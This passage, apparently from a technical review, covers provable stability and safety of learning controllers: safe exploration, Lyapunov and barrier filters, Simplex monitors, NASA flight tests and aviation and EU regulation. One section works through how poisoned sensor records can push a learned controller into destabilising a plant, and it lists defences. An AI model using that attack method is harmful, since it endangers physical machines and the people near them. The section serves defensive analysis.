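where L_f and L_π limit the slopes of the plant and the controller. If every grid point with V(x) ≤ c passes, the whole set V ≤ c belongs to the real plant's region of attraction, with probability at least 1 − δ.

As an example, take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with u = −0.7x and V = x², for states between −1 and 1. Then L_V = 2, L_f = 1.2, L_π = 0.7 and L = 6.08. Suppose that at x = 0.8 the model correctly predicts a next state of 0.4, with an error bound of 0.1, so U = 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.36. The point passes with τ = 0.01, where the limit is 0.58, but the same loop fails the check at that point with τ = 0.05, because the limit drops to 0.34.

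Like the verifiers in the previous section, this test fails close to the target. It fails when |x| is below about 0.28, even with a perfect model and τ = 0.01. Berkenkamp's method relies on the starting controller in that region, so a revised controller needs a separate argument there, such as one based on its linearisation.

Learning then proceeds in a cycle.

1. Revise the controller to reduce the predicted cost, with a penalty for failing the decrease test.
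2. Find the largest c for which every grid point with V ≤ c passes under the revised controller.
3. Find the pairs of state and input from which the next state certainly stays in that set, meaning those with Uₙ(x, u) ≤ c.
4. Drive the plant to the most uncertain of these pairs and take a measurement, with the certified controller as a backup.
5. Update the Gaussian process and repeat.

A test input may raise V as long as the next state stays in the certified set. In the scalar example with c = 1 and an error bound of 0.1, the controller applies −0.35 at x = 0.5, but the learner may safely try anything from about −1.49 to 0.29. This lets it gather data on actions that a better controller might use. As the error bounds shrink, more grid points pass and the certified set can grow. If a revision would shrink the set, the learner keeps the previous controller.

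Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove that an idealised version explores as far as it safely can. They assume that the norm of g associated with the kernel is at most B, and that the noise has Gaussian-like tails with scale s. They then set

βₙ = B + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where γₙ measures how much n measurements can reveal about g. With probability at least 1 − δ, every claimed region lies inside the true one and no test takes the plant outside it. After finitely many measurements, the learner can also test every pair that an ideal competitor could reach, where this competitor starts from the same safe set and knows the next value of V to within ε. The required number of measurements grows at least as fast as 1/ε². The idealised version has to solve an intractable optimisation problem, however, and the practical cycle above gives up the exploration guarantee.

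They tested the practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model was linear, underestimated the mass and ignored friction, so the controller designed from it stabilized the pendulum only in a small region. The new controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. For V, they used the estimated future cost from each state. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true stable region. Control had improved greatly, and the pendulum never fell.

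The pendulum result has a weaker statistical guarantee than the theorem. The theoretical βₙ made learning too slow, so the experiment used a fixed value of 2. For a normal distribution, this gives bounds that hold with about 95 per cent probability at each state separately, whereas the theorem requires them to hold at all states at once.

### Assumptions the data cannot confirm

The norm of g reflects both its size and how sharply it varies. Data can show that B, the assumed limit on this norm, is too small, but not that it is large enough. If k(z, z) = 1, a single noiseless measurement of g = 2 proves that the norm is at least 2. But however many measurements there are, a function with a narrow spike between them can fit the same data and have a much larger norm.

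The certificate depends on the assumed limit B. With s = 0.1, γₙ = 10 and δ = 0.01, βₙ is about 2.6 for B = 1 and 6.6 for B = 5. Assuming B = 1 when the true value is 5 therefore makes the error bars too narrow by a factor of about 2.5. The failure probability δ does not account for this mistake.

The choice of kernel matters just as much. In the example with one measurement, σ was 0.80 one unit from the measurement. If the engineer assumes a length scale five times longer, meaning that the function varies more slowly, σ at that point is 0.22. Engineers often fit the length scale to the data, but the theorem takes the kernel as given.

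The plant must also stay the same. Suppose early data place a between 1.1 and 1.3, then a drifts to 1.35, and later data place it between 1.25 and 1.45. Both ranges were correct when the learner computed them, but their intersection, 1.25 to 1.3, excludes the true value. A larger change would leave the intersection empty, so the learner could detect the problem.

One can weaken this assumption by setting a maximum drift rate and widening old ranges accordingly. If the parameter a changes by at most 0.001 per second, a range extending 0.1 on either side of the estimate extends 1.0 after 15 minutes. At that point the certainty-equivalent gain loses its guarantee. The certificate is therefore valid only for a limited time, and the learner must keep returning to old states to measure them again. The engineer still has to assume the maximum drift rate.

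The norm and the kernel are easier to replace. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that their safety test works with any statistical model with reliable error bars, and that they need a Gaussian process only for the exploration analysis. Any replacement model still needs an error bound over the whole region, including states the plant has not yet visited.

### Certifying again after each update

The cycle above certifies every revised controller before using it. As long as V stays the same, the learner can switch whenever the state is inside the new certified set. If an update also changes V, the current state may lie outside the new set. Suppose the old certificate covers |x| < 4, the new one covers |x| < 2, and the state is x = 3. The new proof does not apply to this state, so the old controller has to keep running until |x| falls below 2. If disturbances prevent the old loop from bringing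 the state that close to zero, the switch may never become safe.

Switches between Lyapunov functions must also be far enough apart to satisfy the dwell-time bound, because V can jump at each switch. This could be a problem in the pendulum experiment, since the future cost depends on the controller. If the engineer recomputed V after each revision, the proof for a fixed V would no longer cover the sequence of controllers.

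Certification can be slow if the plant never changes, because the last certified controller can run indefinitely. On a drifting plant, a certificate may expire before the next one is ready. Verifying the planar quadrotor in the previous section took 1.1 hours, which is far too long if each certificate lasts only 15 minutes. The engineer would then need a more cautious controller whose certificate covers a wider set of models.

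### Filtering each action

A filter doesn't need to certify each new controller, because it checks the actions instead. Cirrincione and Fagiolini use one for robot arms, where a learned policy adds a correction to the Slotine–Li adaptive controller. They write the dynamics as dx/dt = h(x) + g(x)τ, where τ is the vector of motor torques, so that

dV/dt = a + bᵀτ, with a = ∇Vᵀh and b = gᵀ∇V.

The filter requires dV/dt ≤ −αV, where α is the chosen decay rate. This is the same as bᵀτ ≤ c, with c = −a − αV. If the policy proposes a torque τ₀ that violates the inequality, the filter applies the nearest torque that satisfies it:

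τ = τ₀ − [max(0, bᵀτ₀ − c)/‖b‖²] b.

For the plant dx/dt = x + u with V = x² and α = 1, the condition at x = 1 is u ≤ −1.5. A proposed u of −2 passes unchanged, and a proposed u of −1 is changed to −1.5. The policy can change without affecting the guarantee, as long as V stays fixed and the model used to compute a and b is correct.

### Where the filter has no control

When b = 0, the torque has no effect on dV/dt, so the filter can't make V fall faster. The plant's own motion must already make V fall at the required rate.

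Whether any input can satisfy the filter's condition, dV/dt ≤ −αV, depends on the choice of V. Consider a cart on a frictionless track, with position x₁ and velocity x₂ that obey dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. With V = x₁² + x₂², the coefficient b of u in dV/dt is zero whenever the cart is at rest. If the cart is at rest away from the target, V is positive but dV/dt is zero for every u, so no input satisfies the condition for any α > 0. With V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², b is zero when x₂ = −x₁/2. At those states dV/dt = −V, so the filter works for any α up to 1.

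States close to b = 0 also cause numerical trouble. The size of the correction is the violation divided by ‖b‖, so a violation of 0.01 with ‖b‖ = 0.001 produces a torque change of 10. Cirrincione and Fagiolini found that this could destabilise their simulated arm when it carried no payload. Switching the filter off for very small ‖b‖ reduced the instability but did not remove it.

Their choice of state is also a problem, because it includes both the joint angles and the tracking errors. V is at least a small constant times the squared length of this state vector. By their theorem, V decays exponentially to zero, which would force both the angles and the errors to zero. But an arm that follows a moving reference without error has to keep moving, so its joint angles can't stay at zero. The theorem's conditions must therefore eventually fail on the sinusoidal paths in their tests, although V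 could still decay for part of a short run.

### Allowing for model error

A learned model gives the filter only an estimate of h. If the estimate is wrong by at most d and the gradient of V never exceeds L_V, the calculated dV/dt is wrong by at most L_V d. The robust filter therefore requires

bᵀτ ≤ c − L_V d.

This would guarantee the chosen decay rate on the real plant, but the condition fails at the target unless the model is perfect. There, a, b and V are all zero, so the condition becomes 0 ≤ −L_V d. With a fixed margin, one can prove only convergence to a neighbourhood of the target.

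The margin is also hard to calibrate. Cirrincione and Fagiolini estimate the model error d from the network's training loss. They acknowledge that the loss measures average error, whereas the proof requires the largest error in the region. Their conservative value for L_V is about 600, so a model error of 0.01 would require a margin of 6.

In simulation on a two-joint arm with a 0.4 kg payload, the controller without a robust margin reduced the typical tracking error by 41 per cent, from 0.417 to 0.247 radians. With five times the friction, the reduction was 24 per cent. Adding a margin of 0.5 made tracking 6 per cent worse than the Slotine–Li baseline under normal friction and 13 per cent worse under high friction. The version that performed best had no margin, so the robust theorem does not cover it.

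A separate set of runs covered other payloads, all within the range used in training. The table gives the tracking error in radians.

| Payload | Baseline, normal friction | Learned, normal friction | Baseline, high friction | Learned, high friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.500 | 22.103 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| 0.2 kg | 0.418 | 3.602 | 0.400 | 0.917 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.416 | 0.194 | 0.405 | 0.209 |
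| 0.6 kg | 0.459 | 0.491 | 0.450 | 0.389 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.575 | 0.723 | 0.544 | 0.748 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.689 | 0.879 | 0.646 | 0.861 |

The learned controller was clearly better at only one payload. The paper's text also claims a 32 per cent improvement at 0.2 kg with high friction, which contradicts the table.

### When the certificate learns too

In this design, V is a network trained alongside the policy. At 0.4 kg and normal friction, replacing it with a classical energy-like function cut the improvement from 41 per cent to 5 per cent. The learned V therefore both checks the policy and, through its corrections, shapes how the arm moves.

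On a simulated arm with seven joints, training from scratch gave a tracking error of 0.165 radians, and the filter intervened on 36 per cent of steps. Cirrincione and Fagiolini then tried nine variants, each resumed from a partly trained policy and certificate. Seven used different reward functions, one used normal friction, and one put a 30 per cent mass error in the nominal model. All nine had tracking errors between 0.178 and 0.186 radians, and the filter intervened on about 70 per cent of steps. Resuming with the reward that had worked when training from scratch gave the same poor result.

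These runs lost performance but did not diverge. Their explanation is that V adapts to the policy that generates its training data, and the filter then resists departures from that policy. They recommend retraining the certificate from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes. But a controller that learns in operation always resumes from its current state, and discarding its certificate would leave it without protection while it trained a new one.

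Changing V during operation would also weaken the stability proof, because V could jump at the change. The constants reported for the smaller arm allow two valid certificates to differ by a factor of about 100,000 at the same state. At a decay rate of α = 0.5, V would take 23 seconds to fall back after a jump of that size, and the training episodes lasted five seconds.

### State and parameters as one system

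The methods described so far treat learning as a series of interruptions to a control loop. One can instead combine the plant state and the learner's parameters into a single state and check whether the resulting system is stable. Classical adaptive control does this by including the parameter error in the Lyapunov function V. Some recent work applies the same idea to neural networks.

In *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, Katende (2025) combines a network's parameters and internal activations into one state S, which changes with each training step. The learning stability profile measures how strongly small changes in the input, the initial parameters or any single update affect later values of S. If the matrix Aₜ describes how step t transforms a small change, the combined effect of many steps is a product of such matrices, which presents the same difficulty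 as in switched linear systems.

Katende's main theorem controls the product with a sequence of functions Vₜ that satisfy

m‖z‖² ≤ Vₜ(z) ≤ M‖z‖² and Vₜ₊₁(Aₜz) − Vₜ(z) ≤ −γ‖z‖²

for every small change z. After k steps, the change is then at most √(M/m) (1 − γ/M)^(k/2) times its original size. With m = 1, M = 4 and γ = 1, it may double at first, but it must be smaller than it started after five steps.

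The proof requires every change to shrink in this sense, including changes to the parameters. This condition fails if two parameters affect the output only through their sum, as in the earlier example of a learner that does not contract. The theorem also describes small changes around one training run, and the system has no physical plant. To use the theorem for control, an engineer would have to include the plant state in S and find functions Vₜ for the larger system.

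Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-Stable Adaptive Control for Multimodal Concept Drift*, study a classifier that receives text and images whose statistics change over time. Their controller raises the learning rate when the prediction error e grows, up to a limit, and gives more weight to whichever of the two sources has recently been more accurate. With V = ½e², they bound the change in V by

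−γ₁ηe² + γ₂η|e||δ| + smaller terms,

where η is the learning rate, δ is the drift in the data and the γs are positive constants. Apart from the smaller terms, V falls whenever |e| exceeds (γ₂/γ₁)|δ|. The theorem therefore gives ultimate boundedness, with a bound that depends on the drift.

Pan and colleagues assume that the drift is bounded, that the model can represent each new situation, and that the error changes smoothly. Their argument depends on the term −γ₁ηe², which requires learning to reduce the error. The smoothness assumption, from which they derive this term, doesn't guarantee that reduction, since the rule e(t+1) = 2e(t) is smooth and diverges. They also conclude that the error goes to zero once the drift stops, which cannot happen if the best possible classifier still makes mistakes.

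In their experiment on a misinformation dataset, the error fluctuated but stayed contained after the data changed. If e is a difference between probabilities, as they suggest, it can never exceed one, so this result is weak evidence of stability. Unlike a controller's actions, the classifier's predictions also do not change the data it receives next.

### When the controller changes its own data

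Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, include that feedback. They follow the probability distribution μ of the plant state instead of a single trajectory. For controller parameters θ, the transfer operator P(θ) turns the distribution at one step into the distribution at the next. The combined system is

μₙ₊₁ = P(θₙ) μₙ, θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − ηΓG(μₙ, θₙ),

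where G is the gradient of the loss averaged over μₙ, η is the learning rate and Γ is a fixed matrix. At an equilibrium, the controller keeps the distribution unchanged, and the average gradient over that distribution is zero.

Near an equilibrium, a small change in θ affects G directly, by an amount H. It also gradually shifts the distribution of states, and the resulting change in the data affects G by a further amount D. The theorem requires P and G to be differentiable. When θ is held at its equilibrium value, the state distribution must also converge exponentially to its equilibrium, a condition stated as a spectral radius below one for P acting on differences between distributions. Finally, every eigenvalue of Γ(H + D) must have a positive real part. If these conditions hold and the learning rate is small enough, both the distribution and the parameters converge exponentially from nearby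 starting points.

An analysis of fixed data would miss the term D. Suppose there is one parameter, with Γ = 1 and H = 0.2. On fixed data, slow learning converges. But if D = −0.3, each correction shifts the plant towards data that make the error larger, and learning diverges however small the learning rate is. In one of their simulations the effect of D helped, raising the slowest convergence rate from 0.087 to 0.235, in units of the learning rate.

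These results require a controller that already stabilises the plant in a statistical sense. They also use a gradient averaged over the whole distribution at each step, whereas a controller on one machine observes one state at a time. In the detailed example, reflecting boundaries keep the state between −2 and 2, so it could not diverge even with a bad controller.

A simulation by Galatolo and Lippi shows how a learned correction can make a control loop unstable when the rest of the controller changes. They trained the correction offline while a strong feedback law, u = −0.8x, controlled the plant, then deployed it with the weaker law u = −0.25x. Near the target, the loop multiplied a deviation by about 0.71 per step during training but by 1.26 after deployment. The training rule used the deployed system's intended response as its reference, so the correction learned to cancel part of the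 strong feedback. More accurate training would have raised the factor after deployment to 1.35.

After deployment, the state moved away from the target and gathered around −1.4 and 1.4. Online learning, helped by the more varied data, eventually brought it back. With the weaker law used in training as well, the state stayed near the target throughout.

The theorem guarantees that a safe range of learning rates exists but does not give its width. In a simpler version of the example, where the correction can match the unknown force exactly, the linear analysis gave a limit of about 2.0 for the learning rate. At 1.85, the oscillations in the parameters died out. Between 2.0 and about 2.19, the parameters settled into alternating within bounds, and the state stayed near the target. Above 2.19, the learned gain crossed the value at which the plant itself becomes unstable, and the state ranged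 over the whole interval.

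## Is a provably stable learning controller safe to deploy?

A controller can wreck the machine it runs even when every assumption of its stability proof holds, because proving that signals are bounded doesn't limit the size of the bound. Brian Anderson has remarked that such a theorem would allow a current of a megaampere in a 10-watt motor. Ng and Kim's bound for the matrices S and T is more than 10¹⁵⁹ times the largest disturbance, which is also too large to rule out damage.

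Safety also depends on where the state goes on its way to the target, so a tighter bound would not be enough. For example, a cart on a frictionless track has position p and velocity v, and its motor sets its acceleration u. Under u = −p − v, the cart converges exponentially to p = 0. Starting at rest from p = 1, it first overshoots to about −0.16, so it would hit a wall at −0.1. The controller u = −p − 2v brings it from the same start to the target without overshooting, but no quadratic Lyapunov function can prove that this controller avoids the wall. Such a function takes the same value at (p, v) and (−p, −v), so any sublevel set that contains the start (1, 0) also contains (−1, 0), which is behind the wall.

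A stable loop can also settle in the wrong place. If an altimeter reads 10 metres too high, a stable altitude controller holds the aircraft 10 metres below the commanded height. Adaptation doesn't correct this, because the measured error is zero.

A controller can have a stability guarantee without a guarantee that it satisfies safety constraints, or the reverse, so engineers state safety limits as separate constraints on the state and input. Schoellig and colleagues also list constraint satisfaction separately from stability in their comparison of learning methods.

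### Barrier functions

A control barrier function is the counterpart of a Lyapunov function for staying inside a set. The engineer describes the safe set as the states where h(x) ≥ 0, and requires that at each of them some available input achieves

dh/dt ≥ −αh, with α > 0.

If the controller always picks such an input, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h may rise or fall, but it must fall more slowly as it nears the edge of the set.

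Finding h is the hard part, as it is with V. Suppose a cart approaches a wall at distance s with speed v, and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 unit of speed per unit of time. The obvious choice, h = s, fails because its derivative is −v, which the brakes cannot change at once. Subtracting the stopping distance gives a function that works:

h = s − v²/2.

With braking b, the derivative is −v(1 − b), so the condition becomes b ≥ 1 − αh/v. At s = 4, v = 2 and α = 0.5, the cart must brake with at least half its full force. At h = 0 it must brake with its full force, which is the most it can do. A filter can enforce this condition on any learned policy by making the smallest change to each proposed input that satisfies it, like the Lyapunov filters of the previous section.

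This certificate, too, applies only to the model. If the true maximum braking is 0.8 instead of 1, a cart at distance 2 with speed 2 is on the edge of the supposedly safe set, and it hits the wall at a speed of about 0.9. To allow for such errors, suppose that the model's dx/dt is wrong by at most ε and that the gradient of h never exceeds L. The filter then has to require

dh/dt ≥ −αh + Lε,

where dh/dt is the value computed from the model. Without the extra term, h can fall as low as −Lε/α. The equivalent margin in a Lyapunov filter makes the condition impossible to satisfy at the target. Here it matters mainly near the edge of the set, so it need not prevent convergence to a target well inside.

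### When safety and convergence conflict

An actuator that can satisfy the Lyapunov condition and the barrier condition separately may be too weak to satisfy both together. For example, a drone with a top airspeed of 1 is flying along a wall at the minimum permitted clearance, while a wind of 0.8 blows towards the wall. Its target is 4 units ahead and 1 unit farther from the wall, so V, the squared distance to the target, is 17. To keep its clearance, the drone must direct 0.8 of its airspeed away from the wall, which leaves √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 for moving forwards. V then falls at a rate of 4.8, or 28 per cent of its value per unit of time.

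Without the wall constraint, the drone could reduce V at a rate of 39 per cent, so it could meet a Lyapunov condition that requires 30 per cent. It could also meet the barrier condition alone, but no available airspeed meets both. A top airspeed of 2 would remove the conflict.

Engineers usually treat the barrier as a hard constraint and let the controller violate the Lyapunov condition at a penalty, which gives up the proof of convergence. If a round obstacle lies exactly between a robot and its target, a filter that only removes the unsafe part of a direct approach stops the robot at the obstacle's edge, where it stays safe but never reaches the target.

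### False data in the model

Both kinds of filter assume that the measured state is correct. When a sensor gives false readings, a fixed controller acts wrongly for as long as the fault lasts. A learning controller also updates its model from the false readings, so the effect can outlast the fault.

A learning controller for the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) has the coefficient on u correctly fixed at 1 and estimates the coefficient on x as â. If a fault makes the sensor report half the true state, each new reading equals 1.2 times the last reading plus half the input, but the controller's model still includes the full input. With the feedback u = −â times the reading, each update gives a new estimate of 1.2 + 0.5â, so the estimate settles at 2.4. This is twice the true value, which exactly compensates for the halved readings, and the loop works as well as it did before the fault.

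The system becomes unstable when a technician replaces the sensor. With correct readings, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2, so its magnitude grows by 20 per cent a step. If the learner's stored data count as much as 10,000 readings with a typical size of 1, the state reaches a magnitude of about 19 before the new data bring the estimate back into the stable range. A fixed controller with a gain of 1.2 would have multiplied the state by 0.6 at each step during the fault and by 0 after it.

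Alessio Russo and Alexandre Proutiere showed in 2021 that an attacker who makes small, well-chosen changes to a dataset can cause data-driven design methods to produce a controller that destabilises the plant. Finding the most damaging change is a hard optimisation problem, but a locally optimal change was enough in their simulations.

An attacker can most easily corrupt the parts of a model that the data barely determine. In an earlier example, the plant ran under u = −0.7x, and the coefficients 0.57 and 0.1 fitted the data as well as the true 1.2 and 1. Suppose the controller adds probing noise e with a standard deviation of 0.1 to tell the two pairs apart, and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1. The learner stores each step as a record of state, input and next state. If an attacker subtracts 0.9e from every recorded next state, 0.57 and 0.1 become the better fit. The change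 is typically about 0.09, much smaller than the disturbances, so the prediction errors look normal. A controller redesigned from that pair multiplies the real plant's state by −4.5 at each step.

Every defence depends on a limit to what the attacker can do:

- Robust regression and outlier tests discard records that don't fit. They need most of the data to be good and the false records to stand out, which they do not in this example.
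- Redundant sensors let the controller work out which ones disagree. In general, this requires that fewer than half of them are false.
- Secret probing noise exposes false readings that don't respond to it correctly. The attacker in the example defeats this because they know e.
- A fixed range for the model's parameters limits how far any data can move it. If one Lyapunov function covers the whole range, poisoned data can make control worse but cannot make the loop unstable, provided that the range contains the true plant and the controller acts on correct measurements.

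A learner that narrows its range of possible parameters by intersecting successive estimates loses some of this last protection, because a single false measurement can exclude the true parameters and later data cannot restore them.

### A monitor and a backup

Run-time assurance is designed for learning controllers that nobody can verify. It adds a simple, verified controller and a monitor that switches to that controller when the state gets too close to the edge of a safe region. The best-known version is Lui Sha's Simplex architecture.

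The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover. On the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) with inputs limited to between −1 and 1, the backup u = −x, clipped to those limits, recovers any state smaller than 5 in magnitude. Switching at 5 is too late, because the learner might push in the wrong direction until then. Its worst input takes a positive x to 1.2x + 1, which is below 5 only if x is below 3.33. The table adds further uncertainties one at a time.

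| What the monitor allows for | Largest state the backup can recover | State reading at which the monitor must switch |
|---|---|---|
| Known plant, no disturbance | 5 | 3.33 |
| Also disturbances of up to 0.2 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Also a coefficient anywhere from 1.1 to 1.3 | 2.67 | 1.13 |
| Also sensor errors of up to 0.1 | 2.67 | 1.03 |
| Also a delay of one step in switching | 2.67 | no safe value |

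In the last row, the learner could push the state from zero to 2.76 before the backup takes over. The engineer can restore the guarantee by limiting the learner's inputs to 0.5, which allows a switching point of about 0.5.

So the only information the monitor needs about the learner is the limits on its inputs. It also needs an accurate measurement of the state, a range that contains the true plant, a bound on the disturbances, the switching delay and the set of states from which the backup can recover. An error in the learner's model can disable the protection too if the plant's range comes from that model, and false readings can affect both the monitor and the learner if they share sensors. The X-15-3's gain changer had a related problem because it gauged its stability margin from a signal that electrical noise could distort.

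If the system has more than one state, the backup must also keep control long enough to satisfy a dwell-time condition before handing it back.

### Learning to fly in the air

NASA has tested online learning on a small uncrewed aeroplane, with a human pilot as the backup. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2021) describes the flights, which were part of the Learn-to-Fly programme. The programme aims to use modelling in flight to replace much of the wind-tunnel testing and analysis done before a new aircraft flies.

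The aircraft re-estimated its aerodynamic model five times a second. Small sinusoidal movements of the control surfaces excited the aircraft's dynamics, and a least-squares method selected the model's terms. The baseline controller used the latest model to cancel the aircraft's nonlinear behaviour and to set its own gains. An L1 adaptive controller compensated for the remaining error while the model was still poor. In simulation, Snyder and colleagues found that rejecting disturbances too well made the aerodynamics harder to identify.

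In the first two flights, a pilot on the ground flew the aircraft while the automatic controller learned its model, and the controller then took over. The handover caused no significant transients with or without the L1 part, and the version with L1 also recovered the aircraft after an approach to a stall. The two versions had learned different models, so the flights don't show which controller was better.

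In the next three flights, learning and control ran at the same time. The initial model described a stable aircraft, but a hidden feedback loop moved a control surface to make the real aircraft less stable. Neither the learner nor the controller had measurements of that surface.

In the hardest pitch test, the aircraft oscillated a couple of times, including one large excursion. For the first few seconds, the baseline controller was still using the wrong model. The learner then identified the instability, the controller changed its gain, and the flight became fairly smooth. The human pilot could barely control the same configuration, even with the stick at or near its limits. In the roll test, the hidden loop made the aircraft neutrally stable rather than unstable, and the aircraft oscillated a few times in roll before tracking improved.

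The stability proof didn't cover these flights. Each new model changed the desired dynamics, so Snyder and colleagues needed a dwell-time condition. They divided the possible natural frequencies, from 0.5 to 20 radians per second, into four bands and found a Lyapunov function for each. The functions could differ by a factor of 4.5 and decayed at a rate of 0.7 per second, which requires

ln(4.5)/0.7 = 2.15 seconds

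between updates. In flight, the updates came every 0.2 seconds. At that decay rate, such frequent updates would be safe only if the functions differed by less than 15 per cent. They found no set of functions that proved stability at the actual update rate.

Snyder and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, that the frequency range may have been too wide, and that the desired dynamics settled within a few seconds. These are good reasons why the aircraft might be stable, but the evidence that it was comes from the flights. Snyder and colleagues also acknowledge that the initial model error probably included kinds of uncertainty that the paper's theorem does not allow.

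The aircraft had other safeguards. The pilot took off and landed in the normal configuration, engaged the learning controller only at altitude, and could take over at any time. Switching off the hidden loop also removed the instability, an option that an aircraft unstable by design wouldn't have. Snyder and colleagues never tested the autopilot without its L1 part on the destabilised aircraft because they considered it too risky, so the flights don't show how much of the recovery was due to that part.

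### What aviation regulators accept

The main US statement is the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, according to FAA (2024) slides. It separates "learned AI", which stays fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing.

The FAA expects its existing performance-based rules to be adequate for learned AI, although engineers need new ways to show compliance. Developers normally trace each piece of software to a requirement, but they can't do this for a network's weights. They may retrain a system on data from service, but each new version must go through safety assurance before use.

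Nobody can qualify each version of a learning AI, so the FAA concludes that assurance has to address the learning itself. It treats this as a research topic and warns that such systems may need new regulations, for example for active monitoring or recurrent certification. It suggests gaining experience with AI first in experimental aircraft and small drones, where society accepts more risk than in scheduled passenger flights.

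Whether a system is learned or learning AI depends on whether its algorithm changes in operation, not on its size or complexity. A network with millions of weights is learned AI if it is frozen. Neural-Fly would count as learning AI because it updates a few coefficients in flight, even though its network is frozen.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, starts from a similar position. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning guidance, from March 2024, covers only models that developers train offline and freeze before approval, so it excludes online learning. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which EASA includes operations with little or no human intervention in real time. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself bring online learning into scope,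 since a developer can train a policy in simulation and freeze it.

Binding requirements are further behind. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning will be covered later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

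Guidance for frozen systems is also unfinished. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* that both regulators were still developing their guidance.

### The EU AI Act

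Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. The article also calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

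These provisions cover several of the dangers described above, but they don't include a test for stability. A controller's outputs always influence its future inputs, since that is the purpose of feedback. The article therefore leaves unclear what the developer of a learning controller would have to prove.

The obligations do not apply yet. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for safety components in products that other EU laws cover. For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act's requirements take effect mostly through those other laws. EASA wrote its proposal in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15, so these requirements would apply to a learning flight controller mainly through aviation rules.

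Where the Act applies directly, Article 43 lets developers update a learning system without a new assessment. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the developer specified them in advance and documented them for the initial assessment. A controller could meet this condition if it stays within a set of models certified beforehand, but not if it can adopt any model that fits its data.
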